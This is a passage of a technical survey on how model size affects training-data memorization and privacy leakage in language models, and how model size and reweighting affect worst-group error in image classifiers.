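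A model may complete "The special prosecutor was" with a famous prosecutor's name because it memorized that sentence or because the name is common. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, proposed a way to tell these cases apart without retraining the model. For an opening $p$ and a continuation $s$, they count the passage as memorized only if

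$$P(s \mid p) > m \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} > n.$$

Here $p$ stands for a piece of text, not a probability as in the earlier formula. The first condition is the usual requirement that the model be likely enough to output the continuation. In the second, $P(s)$ is the probability of the same continuation after an average opening, which the researchers estimated from 5,000 random passages of training data. A high ratio means that the continuation is tied to this particular opening. The phrase "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" had a ratio of only 3.0, since Jaworski's name is common in writing about Watergate. "Misguided members of the Autonomie Club" had a ratio of 3,358.

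Tiwari and colleagues applied the metric to OPT models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters and Llama models of 3 to 13 billion. Larger models had more extractable passages and more memorized ones, but the memorized share of the extractable passages generally fell as size increased. In the largest models, 55% to 90% of the extractable passages failed the second condition. The highest percentages came from tests where the continuation was a four-token name of a person, place or organization.

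Suppose a small model can output 100 training passages, of which it has memorized 60, while a large one can output 400, of which it has memorized 120. The large model can output four times as many passages but has memorized only twice as many. It is still the greater risk, but by less than the extraction counts suggest.

The correction matters less for the GPT-Neo results than those percentages imply. Carlini and colleagues had already found that GPT-2 could guess about 6 of the 40 percentage points on their main sample. That sample contained many repeated passages of 50 tokens or more, which are hard to guess and easy to memorize. Tiwari and colleagues used ordinary passages and short names, which models can guess much more often. GPT-2 may also have missed passages that a stronger model would guess, so 6% is probably too small a correction for the largest models.

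The metric is only an approximation. To validate it, the researchers chose 50 passages and retrained a 124-million-parameter model without each one in turn. The resulting drop in the passage's log-probability correlated with the metric at 0.71. The threshold $n$ also complicates comparisons between model sizes. Tiwari and colleagues set it separately for each model, using passages that are easy to predict, and warn that the two kinds of passage are harder to separate in small models. Some of the fall in the memorized share could therefore come from how the threshold was set.

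### Planted biographies, books and test questions

In existing training data, a passage with many copies may also be simpler than one with few, so it is hard to tell which property made the model memorize it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by planting texts in the training data and choosing the number of copies at random. They trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each of the four combinations, they trained one model on the ordinary web text and one on the same text with the planted texts, for eight models in all.

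The planted material included passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chat logs and questions from standard language-model tests. Each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, although some smaller sets skipped a few of these counts. To keep the counts accurate, the researchers removed documents that already overlapped with the planted texts. The copies together made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

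#### Frequency and order

Both corpora contained the same number of planted copies, so a text with 16 copies appeared about once every 6 billion tokens in the 100-billion-token corpus and once every 31 billion in the 500-billion-token corpus. For the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less on nearly all the tests when trained on the larger corpus. Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk of memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus.

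Memorization also depended on when the texts appeared in training. In six further runs, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and planted the texts only during certain halves or quarters of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, checkpoints showed that the model learned the texts but forgot them by the end of training. When all the copies came in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they were spread over the whole run. A developer can therefore reduce leakage by placing sensitive text early, at least at this size. The timing experiment did not include the 8-billion-parameter model, which might forget less.

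#### Size and type of data

At the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized more of every kind of planted text than the 1-billion-parameter model, and its memorization became measurable with fewer copies. Both models were trained on the same data, so differences in cleaning or duplication cannot explain this gap, though they might for OPT and GPT-Neo.

Developers often train larger models on more data, and the resulting dilution works against the effect of size. This seems to have happened in the membership-inference experiments by Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues.

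The type of text made a difference too:

- **Book passages.** Wei and colleagues expected models to memorize popular books better, since other websites discuss and quote them. The 1-billion-parameter model showed no noticeable difference between popular and obscure books, and the 8-billion-parameter model only a slight one.
- **Biographies.** These described invented people with attributes such as a birthplace, university, email address and random identifier. When an attacker already had most of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens revealed missing details with nearly 100% accuracy after 16 copies. With only the person's name, accuracy was much lower. It also varied between attributes, so the model could reveal one fact from a biography and not another.
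- **Chat logs.** Here the researchers tested whether a model linked a username to the traits that the person's messages implied. Given the traits and ten possible usernames, the same model chose correctly up to 34% of the time for chats with 64 copies, where chance is 10%. Given the username and ten sets of traits, it did little better than chance.
- **Test questions.** A single copy was enough to raise accuracy on three of the tests for models trained on 100 billion tokens. The models mostly did no better on questions they had not seen. On WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous sentences, they did worse on planted questions in a new format than on entirely new questions.

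Models still leaked private facts when Wei and colleagues planted many rewordings of each biography instead of identical copies, so removing exact duplicates would not have protected these people. With many copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on rewordings answered more accurately from a name alone than the version trained on identical text.

The results also depend on how sensitive the measurement is. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, memorization was detectable from loss at 4 copies but from verbatim reproduction only at 16. Low sensitivity is a particular problem with small models. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compares models of 1 and 3 billion parameters trained under the same conditions. Exact extraction from the smaller model was too rare for a stable comparison, so the study measured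 partial overlap with the original text. This overlap was also lower for the smaller model. An extraction rate near zero may therefore mean only that a model cannot reproduce 50 tokens without a mistake.

### Whole books

Averages over a training set can hide a work that a model has memorized almost completely. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 titles from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They moved a window of 100 tokens through each book in steps of ten characters. At each position, they computed the probability that the model would produce the last 50 tokens when given the first 50. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one continuation whose probability is above a chosen threshold.

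The table compares coverage of the first *Harry Potter* book with that of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel. A continuation that meets the 1% threshold takes at most 100 attempts to generate on average, and one that meets the 50% threshold takes at most two.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
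|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about 0.6% of passages in a random sample of Books3. But when Cooper and colleagues prompted it with the opening words of *Harry Potter*, it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book. For most of the 200 books tested, including *Sandman Slim*, they could extract little text from any model beyond copyright notices and famous quotations.

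Within a model family, size had a large effect, but mainly on books that the family had memorized to some extent. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* when given long openings. The 8-billion-parameter version could not reproduce most of the book, even with openings of 800 tokens. Coverage of *Sandman Slim* was so low that larger models no longer consistently covered more of the book, and at the 50% threshold the 12-billion-parameter Pythia covered more than the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

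Coverage could also differ greatly between models of similar size. For *The Alchemist*, at a threshold of 0.1%, it was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B. It is unclear whether the Qwen and DeepSeek models were trained on Books3, so differences in training data may explain part of this gap.

Within each size class, newer Llama models generally memorized more of particular books than older ones, even though Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, many more than Llama 1. This can still be consistent with the dilution found in *Hubble*, which applies when the number of copies of a text stays fixed as the training data grows. A larger web crawl probably includes more copies and quotations of a famous book, while an obscure letter would still appear once.

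To check whether matches could occur by chance, the researchers tested the Llama models on four books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage reached the 0.1% threshold. In the book for which they give detailed results, none came within ten orders of magnitude of it. The researchers therefore did not mistake fluent guessing for memorization, despite the low threshold.

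Exact matching exaggerates differences between models because a model must get all 50 tokens right. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.90 has a 0.5% chance of producing all 50. The chance rises to 7.7% at 0.95 per token and 61% at 0.99. A modest gain in how well a model predicts a book can therefore raise the chance of extracting a passage from almost zero to more than half.

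### Inferring a model's size from famous texts

The accuracy of single words changes more smoothly with size, enough to estimate how large a model is. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) asked models to supply the next word in fragments of 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. The fragments ranged from 4 to 24 words or word pieces. He combined the accuracies into a single score $z$ and fitted the relation

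$$\text{parameters in billions} \approx 41.18\,e^{0.62z}$$

to 19 open models of 8 to 405 billion parameters. One additional point on the score corresponds to about 1.9 times as many parameters. The curve explained 95% of the variation in the logarithm of size. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, every estimate was within a factor of two.

Nikolić's choice of texts and scoring helps explain why the fit is close despite the differences over *The Alchemist*. He used public-domain texts that nearly every large training set contains many times, which removes much of the variation in data. He also averaged over many texts and counted single words, so one mistake did not make a whole passage count as a failure.

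All 19 models were dense, meaning that they use all their parameters for every token. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the method gave only a lower limit on the total number of parameters. This limit was correct for all 16 such models but sometimes far below the true total. For one model with one trillion parameters, it was 111 billion. Nikolić also obtained lower limits for commercial models whose developers do not publish their sizes.

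Next-word accuracy reflects general language ability as well as memory. Nikolić partly corrected for this by including scores that subtract a model's accuracy on four recent, obscure texts. His results show that larger models recall heavily repeated text better over a wide range of sizes, but the results do not cover text that appeared only once. They also provide little evidence about the smallest models, since he tested no open model below 8 billion parameters.

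## Fine-tuning on private data from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters

Small models are mostly exposed to sensitive data during fine-tuning. Few organizations can afford to pretrain a language model, and most pretraining text is public. Fine-tuning costs much less, and often its purpose is to teach a model from records that an organization cannot share. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives patient records, hiring files, student essays and support tickets as examples. Such datasets also lack the protection that most web text gets from being a tiny part of a very large corpus.

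### Five models trained the same way

In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned five Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They used public computer code, chatbot conversations and general web text in place of private records. Each run was one pass through a million sequences of 128 tokens. Every model had the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters.

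The researchers counted memorized sequences with the same exact-match test as Carlini and colleagues, using openings of 50 tokens. The base model could already complete some of this public text before fine-tuning, so they excluded those sequences to count only memorization that fine-tuning had caused.

The share of memorized sequences $m$ roughly followed a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

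$$m \propto N^{b}.$$

The largest model has 28 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the law predicts that it memorizes $28^{b}$ times as much. For code this is $28^{0.43} \approx 4.2$. The last column shows this ratio for the ends of each confidence interval.

| Data | Exponent $b$ | 95% confidence interval | Reduction from 14 to 0.5 billion | Range from the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
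| Code | 0.43 | 0.15 to 0.72 | 4.2-fold | 1.6 to 11 |
| Chats | 0.39 | 0.15 to 0.63 | 3.7-fold | 1.6 to 8 |
| Web text | 0.83 | 0.74 to 0.92 | 16-fold | 12 to 21 |

All three exponents lie between 0 and 1, so memorization grew with size but more slowly than the parameter count. The power law fit better than the log-linear trend that Carlini and colleagues found in pretraining. But the fit uses only five models from one family, and the researchers trained the two largest only once per dataset.

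Random variation between runs explains little of the uncertainty. When Borkar and colleagues refitted the laws with different runs of the three smaller models, the exponents barely changed. The intervals for code and chats are wide mainly because the five points do not lie on a straight line, which matters when choosing a small model.

The memorization rates behind the curves can be calculated from the results of a classifier (described below) on a second sample of a million sequences. For the largest model on code, 46.6% of the sequences in the classifier's top 10% were memorized, and these made up 57.7% of all memorized sequences. The overall rate was therefore $0.1 \times 46.6 / 57.7 \approx 8.1\%$. The same calculation gives the other rates.

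| Parameters | Code | Chats | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.8% | 4.2% | 0.010% |
| 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 4.6% | 0.026% |
| 3 billion | 2.7% | 5.9% | 0.048% |
| 7 billion | 4.4% | 10.2% | 0.086% |
| 14 billion | 8.1% | 15.3% | 0.18% |

On code and chats, the smallest model memorized only 8 to 10% less than the model three times its size. The fitted laws predict a reduction of more than a third. Most of the benefit came from moving down from 14 to 3 billion parameters, so a developer choosing between two phone-sized models would gain much less than the exponents suggest. On web text the decline was steady. (The levels are less certain than the comparison between sizes: on the first sample of code, the 1.5-billion-parameter model memorized about 4%, twice the rate in the table.)

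The kind of data affected memorization more than model size did. The smallest model memorized chats at more than 20 times the rate at which the largest model memorized web text.

Repetition explains much of this memorization. Memorized sequences often had copies or near-copies elsewhere in the fine-tuning data, while almost all the sequences that weren't memorized were unique. Many of the memorized sequences from web text were cookie notices and legal disclaimers. The memorization rates therefore apply more to templates and repeated messages than to a letter that appears once.

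Pretraining may also have contributed to the size effect. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a quarter of the memorized code sequences already had a loss below 0.1 per token before fine-tuning. The base model therefore predicted them well, although it could not reproduce them exactly. Larger base models probably predict more public text this well, which would make memorization rise faster with model size. A hospital's unpublished letters would not have been in the pretraining data, so this effect would not apply to them.

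The largest model also memorized 93 to 95% of the sequences that the smallest model memorized. Choosing the smaller model therefore reduces the number of exposed sequences while exposing few that the largest model would not.

### Predicting memorization before training

Borkar and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify these sequences in advance. It uses six measurements of each sequence, all of which the developer can make before fine-tuning:

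- how much a standard compression program shrinks the text;
- the base model's average loss on the text, and how unevenly that loss is spread over the tokens;
- the size of the gradient, which is the adjustment to the parameters that the sequence calls for;
- how much one training step on that sequence alone lowers its loss, in absolute terms and relative to where it started.

The researchers undo each trial step before measuring the next sequence. They then use one ordinary fine-tuning run to label each sequence as memorized or not, and train the classifier to predict those labels from the measurements. The classifier can then score new data before anyone trains on them.

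On Pythia 1.4B, the classifier separated memorized sequences from the rest with an AUC between 0.90 for chats and 0.999 for books. The loss and gradient measurements contributed most to this separation, because models tend to memorize text that is easy to fit. Chats were harder to classify because the model learned roughly a quarter of the memorized ones more slowly than other text with a similar starting loss.

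The researchers tested whether the predictions were useful by removing the top-ranked 10% of sequences and fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model again. Memorization fell from 3.72% to 1.87% on code, from 4.87% to 2.90% on chats, from 0.86% to 0.01% on mathematical text, and to zero on web text and books. Removing a random 10% changed the rates by 7% or less. Removing the top-ranked sequences raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error derived from the loss, by at most 1.6% on new text of the same kind.

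By the fitted law for code, halving memorization would require a model one-fifth the size. Removing a tenth of the data also halved memorization, without shrinking the model. Removing data would probably help less in a larger model, because the top 10% contained 86% of the memorized code for the 1.5-billion-parameter model but only 58% for the 14-billion-parameter one.

A classifier trained on the smallest model's labels also worked on the largest, with an AUC of 0.965 for web text and 0.909 for code, though only 0.734 for chats. A developer could therefore fine-tune a 0.5-billion-parameter model once and use the result to screen data for a much larger one. The screening itself still takes a fair amount of compute. The researchers estimate that the base-model measurements took about 1,100 GPU hours across the whole study, compared with 370 for all the fine-tuning and memorization tests.

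### Why small models forecast pretraining poorly

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about pretraining. They gave Pythia models the first 32 tokens of training sequences and checked whether the models produced the next 32. They then used the sequences that a smaller model had memorized to predict which ones the 12-billion-parameter model would memorize. Precision is the share of the smaller model's memorized sequences that the largest model also memorized. Recall is the share of the largest model's memorized sequences that the smaller model had also memorized.

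| Model used for the forecast | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 410 million | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| 1.4 billion | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 6.9 billion | 88.4% | 79.5% |

A developer who wants to keep certain records out of a large model needs a forecast with high recall, because every sequence the forecast misses is a leak. Forecasts based on the 70-million-parameter model missed four in five of these sequences. Testing the large model partway through training did not help much either. After training on 23 million of its 146 million sequences, the 12-billion-parameter model had memorized only half of the early sequences that it would reproduce at the end.

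The all-or-nothing test may explain some of the misses. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual tokens in Pythia. After 10,000 of 143,000 training steps, the model already predicted more than 80% of the tokens in sequences it would later memorize, almost twice the share in comparison text.

The pretraining and fine-tuning results are consistent. The largest Pythia model memorized 96% of what the smallest did, close to the 93 to 95% for Qwen. Recall would have been just as poor in fine-tuning as in pretraining if Borkar and colleagues had simply used the smallest model's list of memorized examples to predict the largest model's. Given this overlap and the rates in the earlier table, the smallest Qwen model's list would have covered about a fifth of the largest model's memorized code, a quarter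 of its chats and a twentieth of its web text.

The classifier does better because it learns a rule for recognizing memorized text and applies it to measurements from the large model's own base version. A developer about to start pretraining has no base version to measure, so the classifier's success in fine-tuning gives little reason to expect similarly accurate forecasts for pretraining.

### Size, speed and learning rate

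After a single pass, a larger model could have memorized more because it has more capacity or because it learns more from each exposure. Capacity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because at 3.6 bits per parameter even the smallest Qwen model could store 14 bits for every token of its fine-tuning data, ignoring what it had already stored during pretraining. If the main difference is how much a model learns from each exposure, smaller models should catch up with more training.

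Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested this more directly in Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They measured how exposed only the sensitive parts of the data, such as a phone number in a student's essay, were to membership inference. They rescaled the AUC so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect separation, and averaged it over several attacks. In most comparisons they used early stopping, which keeps the version of the model with the lowest loss on held-out data.

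With early stopping, they found no consistent effect of model size. The results differed between their three datasets.

In the medical dataset, each case report had an invented patient identifier, and the attacker tried to match identifiers to diagnoses without seeing the reports. With 20 cases, the score rose from about 0.3 at 70 million parameters to about 0.8 at 410 million and above. When training continued for 40 passes, the smallest model reached 0.65, much closer to the large ones. This is consistent with size affecting how fast models memorize, but the researchers trained each model only once, and with 20 diagnoses even a score of 0.26 could be due to chance. With 2,000 cases, models whose training stopped early leaked noticeably more only at 1 billion parameters and above.

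In the job-application dataset, models had to give a number computed by a hidden rule. Models of 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters all scored about 0.25 with early stopping and about 0.55 after much longer training. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that in this task, size mostly changed how fast the models memorized.

On the student essays, whether larger models leaked more depended on the learning rate. At each of three rates, the 1-billion-parameter model leaked more than the two smaller ones, although the 160-million-parameter model usually leaked less than the 70-million-parameter one. But when the researchers trained the largest model at a tenth of the rate used for the others, it leaked less than the smallest, so comparing only those runs would make larger models look safer.

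The learning rate alone could matter as much as size. On the medical cases, going from the lowest rate to the highest raised the score for one simple attack from about 0.3 to 0.8. Higher rates caused more memorization even among models with the same training loss, and the researchers could not explain why.

With the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model leaked more than the 70-million-parameter model on the essays and the medical cases, and about the same on the job applications, so "no consistent effect" slightly understates the pattern. The experiments are evidence against a smooth relationship between model size and leakage that holds under any training method, but they give little support to the idea that larger models leak less.

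The Qwen comparison avoids the false reversal because it used the same learning rate for every model. But developers often use lower rates for larger models, so the gap in practice may be smaller than the fitted laws predict.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also found that a developer can limit capacity without choosing a smaller model. They hid 20 random four-digit numbers among 2,000 ordinary training examples and fine-tuned a 160-million-parameter model with LoRA adapters. An adapter's rank determines how many trainable parameters it has. The most successful attack scored 0.51 at rank 64 and 0.17 at rank 1, not far above the 0.11 for a model that had never seen the numbers. The model with the rank-1 adapter still predicted held-out examples about as well as the fully fine-tuned model.

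### Faster memorization and slower generalization

Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, measured speed directly and compared it with a kind of generalization. People who learn that robins have a certain bone expect sparrows to have it too, but are less sure about whales. To test language models for this, the researchers invented eight creatures with nonsense names and arranged them in a family tree. Close relatives shared more properties, but the text never mentioned the groups. The researchers mixed these facts into further pretraining of Pythia models (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 models (1 and 7 billion).

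One creature also had a property that the text never attributed to its closest relative. A model that had learned the groups should assign a higher probability to the relative having this property than to it having a distant creature's property. The researchers measured correct generalization as the difference between the two log-probabilities.

Larger Pythia models memorized the stated facts faster but were slower to extend properties to close relatives. When the researchers finished adding the facts, larger models in both model families still generally scored lower on the generalization measure. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can store each fact separately before there is much training pressure to learn the groups.

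Models of every size were trained on the same amount of data, and larger models might generalize as well as smaller ones if given more. Each model also used the learning rate from its original pretraining run. If the larger models had lower rates, as is common, their faster memorization is more striking, but the lower rates could explain some of their slower generalization.

These experiments involved no people, but the trade-off is relevant to both leakage and stereotyping. A model that stores individual facts quickly is more likely to reveal one person's record. Readily extending a property from one member of a group to another is closer to stereotyping, even though that inference was correct for the creatures in these experiments.

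### How far "smaller leaks less" holds

Within one model family, smaller models usually leak less when the data, learning rate and number of passes are the same. In the win-k experiments, larger Pythia models were also much more exposed to membership inference after two passes. The pattern is less clear in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026). Larger models reproduced more personal information in total, but they also revealed more of it before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning consistently increased the amount only in models below 4 billion parameters, and the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen-3 was especially vulnerable.

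*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models repeated more email addresses from their training data, but the rate for phone numbers was low and unrelated to model size.

A smaller model leaks less of the private data it is fine-tuned on, but this advantage is easy to lose. Small models often need more passes over the data or a higher learning rate to do a task well, and both increase memorization. For example, a hospital that moved from a model with 1.5 billion parameters to one with 0.5 billion might cut leakage by a tenth, then lose that gain by training longer to recover the accuracy.

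## Bird and face classifiers and the groups they serve worst

The claim that larger models can rely more on shortcuts rests largely on experiments that Sagawa and colleagues ran on two sets of photographs. Their larger models made fewer mistakes on average than their smaller ones, but many more on the rarest group. Later studies with other training methods mostly found no such harm, and in several of them larger models made fewer mistakes on that group.

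### Two datasets and a weighted loss

Sagawa and colleagues built the first dataset, Waterbirds, for an earlier paper. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forests, oceans and lakes, so that the background matched the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images. The exceptions were 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

The second dataset, CelebA, contains celebrity portraits, and the task is to tell whether the person is blond. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) lists the sizes of CelebA's training groups.

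| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 1,387 | 22,880 |
| Not blond | 66,874 | 71,629 |

Gender alone predicts hair colour poorly here, since three in four women aren't blond. But 98% of the men aren't blond, so a model can do very well by classifying women by their hair and answering "not blond" for almost every man. That rule misclassifies blond men, who make up 0.9% of the training data.

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, in which those 1,387 portraits barely count. Sagawa and colleagues used a reweighted loss instead:

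$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(w; x_i, y_i).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss of a model with parameters $w$ on image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, and $\hat p_{g_i}$ is the fraction of the training data in that image's group. Every group then has the same total weight, so an image of a blond man counts as much as 52 images of non-blond women. The method requires a group label for every training image, but not for new images.

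### Larger models, more errors on the rarest group

For CelebA, the researchers trained ten-layer image networks with widths from 1 to 96. The width sets how many features each layer computes. The number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width, so the widest network had thousands of times as many parameters as the narrowest.

The Waterbirds model consisted of a fixed, pretrained network and a simple classifier trained on its output. Before reaching the classifier, the network's output for each image was multiplied by a random matrix, and negative results were set to zero. The classifier then weighted the resulting numbers, called random features. The number of random features ranged from 1 to 10,000 and was roughly the number of trained parameters.

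| Dataset | Best model | Its worst-group error in training | Its worst-group error on new images | Worst-group error on new images for models with no training errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% | rises to over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 features | 17.7% | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |

On both datasets, average error on new images fell as model size increased. On CelebA, the smallest network had the lowest worst-group error. On Waterbirds, the classifier with 90 features did, so worst-group error fell and then rose with size. This pattern would be expected if too little capacity and spare capacity both increase worst-group error.

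The large CelebA networks correctly classified every blond man in the training set but misclassified most new ones. They had evidently memorized the training portraits, which also makes those portraits natural targets for membership inference.

With unweighted training, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA at every width and about 44% on Waterbirds. The large models trained with the reweighted loss therefore did about as badly as they would have without the weights. Reweighting helped the small models, but this benefit disappeared as the models grew.

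### Counting what is left to memorize

Sagawa and colleagues proposed that a large model tends to learn the rule that leaves the fewest exceptions to memorize. They tested this explanation on synthetic data in which they controlled how informative each feature was.

Each of 3,000 training examples has a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$. Both are either $+1$ or $-1$, and they agree in 90% of the examples. The model's input consists of 100 core numbers, each equal to $y$ plus random noise with variance 100, and 100 spurious numbers, each equal to $a$ plus random noise with variance 1.

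A rough count, which is an illustration and not a calculation from the paper, shows why the shortcut is cheaper. Averaging the 100 core numbers reduces the noise variance to $100/100 = 1$. The average then has the wrong sign with probability

$$\Phi(-1) \approx 0.159,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rule based on the core numbers therefore misclassifies about 476 of the 3,000 examples. The average of the spurious numbers has a noise variance of only 0.01, so it reveals $a$ almost perfectly. A rule based on it misclassifies just the 300 examples in which $a$ and $y$ disagree.

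If the groups were balanced, the spurious rule would misclassify 1,500 examples and the core rule would still misclassify 476. The two rules make the same number of errors when exceptions make up about 16% of the data.

A model can also combine the two averages. The combination with the fewest mistakes leaves only about 210 examples to memorize and misclassifies 54% of new minority examples, whereas the pure shortcut would misclassify all of them. In the actual experiment, the worst-group error of the largest models levelled off at about 55%. This agreement may be partly luck, since training does not literally minimize the number of memorized examples. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%.

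The other simulations gave results in the same direction as the count. When the groups were balanced, large models had a lower worst-group error than every small one. Adding enough noise to the spurious numbers also removed the large models' disadvantage. When the researchers deleted the spurious signal, a large model again did best on the worst group.

### Why the weights stop working

Sagawa and colleagues proved their argument for a linear model in which each example has one core feature, one spurious feature and $N$ features of pure noise. When $N$ is large, the noise in one example is almost unrelated to the noise in any other. The classifier can therefore memorize a single training example, correcting its answer by putting weight on that example's own noise, with almost no effect on other predictions.

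Once such a classifier can fit every example, training moves towards the solution with the smallest weights:

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Each memorized example adds to $\|w\|^2$. If $n_{\min}$ is the number of exceptions, $n$ the size of the training set and $\sigma^2$ the total variance of the noise features, the best classifier that ignores the core feature satisfies

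$$\|w\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2},$$

while every classifier that ignores the spurious feature satisfies

$$\|w\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2},$$

where the $\gamma$s are constants. If exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut needs smaller weights. The full theorem also covers classifiers that use both features. Under its conditions, worst-group error is at least two thirds when there are enough noise features, and below one quarter in a comparable case with none.

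The theorem assumes at least 2,000 ordinary examples for every exception, whereas Waterbirds has about 19. The theorem proves that the mechanism can occur, but the simulations are better evidence that it occurs at more realistic ratios.

The group weights $1/\hat p_g$ do not appear in the minimization problem, so the weighted and unweighted losses lead to the same solution for a classifier that fits every training example. This explains why large reweighted models did about as badly as unweighted ones. A small classifier has to make some mistakes, and the weights influence which ones.

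Large models may do worse on some groups because they fit every exception in the training data, which their size makes possible but not inevitable. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by adding a strong penalty on large weights, which stopped large models from reaching zero training error. This lowered worst-group error in the large reweighted models. With the penalty, larger classifiers did better than smaller ones on Waterbirds, but a small network was still best on CelebA.

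### Discarding most of the data

If a model relies on a shortcut because exceptions are rare in its training data, a developer can increase their share by deleting other examples. Subsampling removes images at random from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest. This leaves 1,387 portraits in each of CelebA's four groups, which together make up 3.4% of the data, and a total of 224 images in Waterbirds.

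After subsampling, larger models did better both on average and on the worst group. The table compares three results on new CelebA portraits.

| Training | Network | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all data | widest | 4.6% | over 50% |
| Reweighted, all data | narrowest | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Subsampled | large enough to fit all its data | 11.1% | 15.1% |

The large subsampled network did better on the worst group than the small reweighted one, with almost the same average error. However, its average error was more than double that of ordinary training.

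Reweighting can also work in larger models if the developer chooses the training settings carefully. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that subsampling and reweighting matched more elaborate methods on accuracy for the worst-served group. Group labels mattered more for choosing among the trained models than for training them.

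Most datasets have no group labels. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) proposes using a fully trained model's sensitivity to perturbations to find the likely exceptions. On Waterbirds, rebalancing with these guesses cut worst-group error from 42.7% to 19.2%, while rebalancing with the true group labels cut it to 14.2%.

### Ordinary training and pretrained models

A developer without group labels usually trains on the ordinary loss. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied this case across a wider range of models. They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of the language model BERT, and compared pretrained versions with versions trained from scratch. Besides Waterbirds and the hair-colour task, they used a CelebA task in which earrings are correlated with lipstick, and MNLI sentence pairs, in which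 words such as "never" in the second sentence are correlated with a contradiction.

Larger models did not do worse on the worst group in any of these settings. For models trained from scratch, size made almost no difference. For pretrained models, worst-group error fell steadily with size on Waterbirds and MNLI and stayed flat on both CelebA tasks. On Waterbirds, replacing ResNet18 (about 12 million parameters) with ResNet152 (about 60 million) reduced worst-group error by about 18%.

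These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who also found that size had little effect under the ordinary loss. Without reweighting, small models already do badly on the worst group, so they have no advantage over larger ones. When Pham and colleagues repeated the random-feature experiment on Waterbirds with the ordinary loss, worst-group error fell with size and then stayed at about 50%.

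Larger models could do better still because of pretraining. In the Waterbirds experiment of Sagawa and colleagues, every classifier used the same pretrained network. Adding random features gave the classifier more room to memorize but no new information about the bird. A larger pretrained network can supply better features. In the synthetic example, suppose that better features reduced the core rule's mistakes from 16% to 5%. The core rule would then leave 150 examples to memorize, fewer than the shortcut's 300 exceptions, so the shortcut would no longer require less memorization.

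For models trained from scratch, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* offers a possible reason for the flat results. It analyses regression with a core and a spurious feature of $d$ dimensions each. Ordinary linear regression with enough data and no penalty on large weights learns, on average, no spurious correlation. A model with far more random features than training examples behaves differently. Even without a penalty, it makes the same predictions as linear regression with a penalty of strength

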